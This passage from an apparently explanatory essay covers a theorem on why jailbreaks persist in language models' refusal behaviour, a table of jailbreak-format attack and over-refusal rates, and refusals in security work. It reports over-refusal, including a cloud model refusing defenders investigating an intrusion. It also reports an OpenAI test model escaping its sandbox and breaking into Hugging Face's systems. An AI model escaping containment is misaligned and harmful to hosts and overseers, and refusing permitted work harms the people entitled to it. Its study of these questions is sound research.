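A model converts a prompt into a large array of numbers, $X$. Small changes to those numbers can affect how harmful the model takes the request to be, how willing it is to answer, or both. Let $g(X)$ be the direction of change that most increases its willingness to answer, and let $\mathcal{U}(X)$ contain the directions that affect its reading of the harm. The refusal-escape direction is the part of $g(X)$ that remains after removing everything in $\mathcal{U}(X)$:

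$$R(X) = g(X) - P_{\mathcal{U}(X)}\,g(X)$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{U}(X)}$ is the projection onto $\mathcal{U}(X)$. If $R(X)$ is zero, a small change can make the publisher's chatbot more likely to name the murderer only by changing how it interprets the reader's question. If $R(X)$ isn't zero, some change makes the chatbot more likely to name the murderer while it still interprets the question correctly. Chen and colleagues connect this with competing objectives, where something other than the harmful request influences the answer.

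The theorem has four premises:

1. Throughout some region of harmful prompts, the directions in $\mathcal{U}(X)$ exist and capture the model's reading of the harm, at least for small changes.
2. The relevant quantities are analytic on a connected region that contains these harmful prompts and some harmless ones. Analytic functions are so smooth that two of them that agree on any small patch of such a region agree on all of it.
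3. Some contributions to $R(X)$ come from parts of the network that training can't adjust directly, such as normalization. The attention and feed-forward layers therefore have to cancel them, and the same layers also produce the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.
4. The function these layers must compute to cancel $R(X)$ on the harmful prompts differs from the one they must compute to behave properly on the harmless prompts.

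So no setting of the model's parameters meets both requirements exactly. Because the layers are analytic functions, if they computed the cancelling function on the harmful prompts, they would also compute it on the harmless ones.

Polynomials, which are also analytic, illustrate both the strength of this argument and its main limit. A polynomial that equals zero throughout the interval from 0 to 1 is zero everywhere, so it can't equal $x^2$ between 5 and 6. But some polynomials stay within a millionth of zero on the first interval and within a millionth of $x^2$ on the second. Requirements that conflict when they must be met exactly may therefore conflict very little when an approximation is enough.

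Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a practical defence may only need to make refusal-escape directions small enough, and they don't prove that every real model satisfies the fourth premise. The theorem also doesn't cover separate classifiers, which have their own parameters. Because attackers type whole tokens and can't freely adjust a model's internal numbers, a nonzero direction doesn't guarantee that a working jailbreak exists in text.

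In experiments with five open models and five kinds of attack, they moved step by step from a harmful prompt to its jailbreak version and found that nearly all the measured shift toward answering lay along the refusal-escape direction. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they treated the model's representation of harm as a single direction among many thousands, and removing one direction usually leaves most of a shift intact. They also note that successful jailbreaks need to be compared with failed ones and with harmless changes to a prompt.

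The theorem is therefore compatible with models that have low rates of both attack success and over-refusal, such as Qwen3.5-27B on HarmBench. Those rates count answers to particular prompts, while the theorem concerns the complete removal of a sensitivity. But the results for Qwen look much less impressive once the requests are disguised. Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests inside ten known jailbreak formats:

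| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | under 0.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 30.9% | 6.0% |

Safety seems to trade off against helpfulness among Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Qwen is the safest of the three and refuses the most harmless requests, while Apertus is the least safe and refuses the fewest. But much over-refusal doesn't make a model safer. Llama and Olmo are less safe than Gemma and also refuse more harmless requests, and GPT-OSS does worse than Qwen on both measures. The developers of these three models could probably improve one measure without worsening the other. Gemma's result may be too favorable because Gemma wrote the test prompts.

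As with look-alike letters, honest users lose little when a model refuses harmless questions in a jailbreak format. Refusals hurt them much more when the honest request and the harmful one are the same text, as often happens in computer security.

### Refusals in security work

Security analysts routinely ask models to explain how an attack works or what a piece of malicious code does. The title of Bianco (2026), *The safety penalty*, refers to the time they lose when a model refuses. The article appeared on the blog of Talos, Cisco's security research group. Cisco sells security products and supported the risk taxonomy released with the Safety Index, so this is an interested party's account.

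Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, running with its safeguards removed for a test, escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bianco, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The switch delayed the company's response, and Bianco points out that most organizations don't have the expertise to make it during an emergency.

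Attackers can choose open models that seldom refuse, or remove the safety training from others. Bianco argues that restrictions therefore hamper defenders while attackers avoid them, and that defenders should track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. The argument is strongest where open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, which Bianco says is increasingly true of reasoning. It is weaker for any hacking ability that only closed models have, because refusals then keep some of that ability from attackers.

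One incident doesn't show how common such refusals are. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of the scale, though not for security work in particular. It reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. This fallback was designed to soften false alarms, but users of Anthropic's programming interface had to turn it on. Otherwise they got an outright refusal for flagged requests, so a false alarm could still leave a task undone.

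Developers give selected users more access. Anthropic provides Claude Mythos, which AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes as the same model without safeguards, to organizations it trusts. OpenAI similarly planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先*, a Chinese news report published shortly before the release. It also trained the model to refuse harmful security requests more reliably. OpenAI's reason was that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them in several protected systems without a person directing each step.

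When a model has such abilities, one harmful answer could do far more damage than one refusal, which supports caution toward unknown users. Selective access preserves most of the model's helpfulness for approved defenders. It does less for a small company or hospital that has never applied and discovers an intrusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other organizations warned in an open letter in August 2026 that AI-driven attacks would become more widespread and that defenders had limited time to prepare. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Selective access will help many of these services only if they are approved before an attack.
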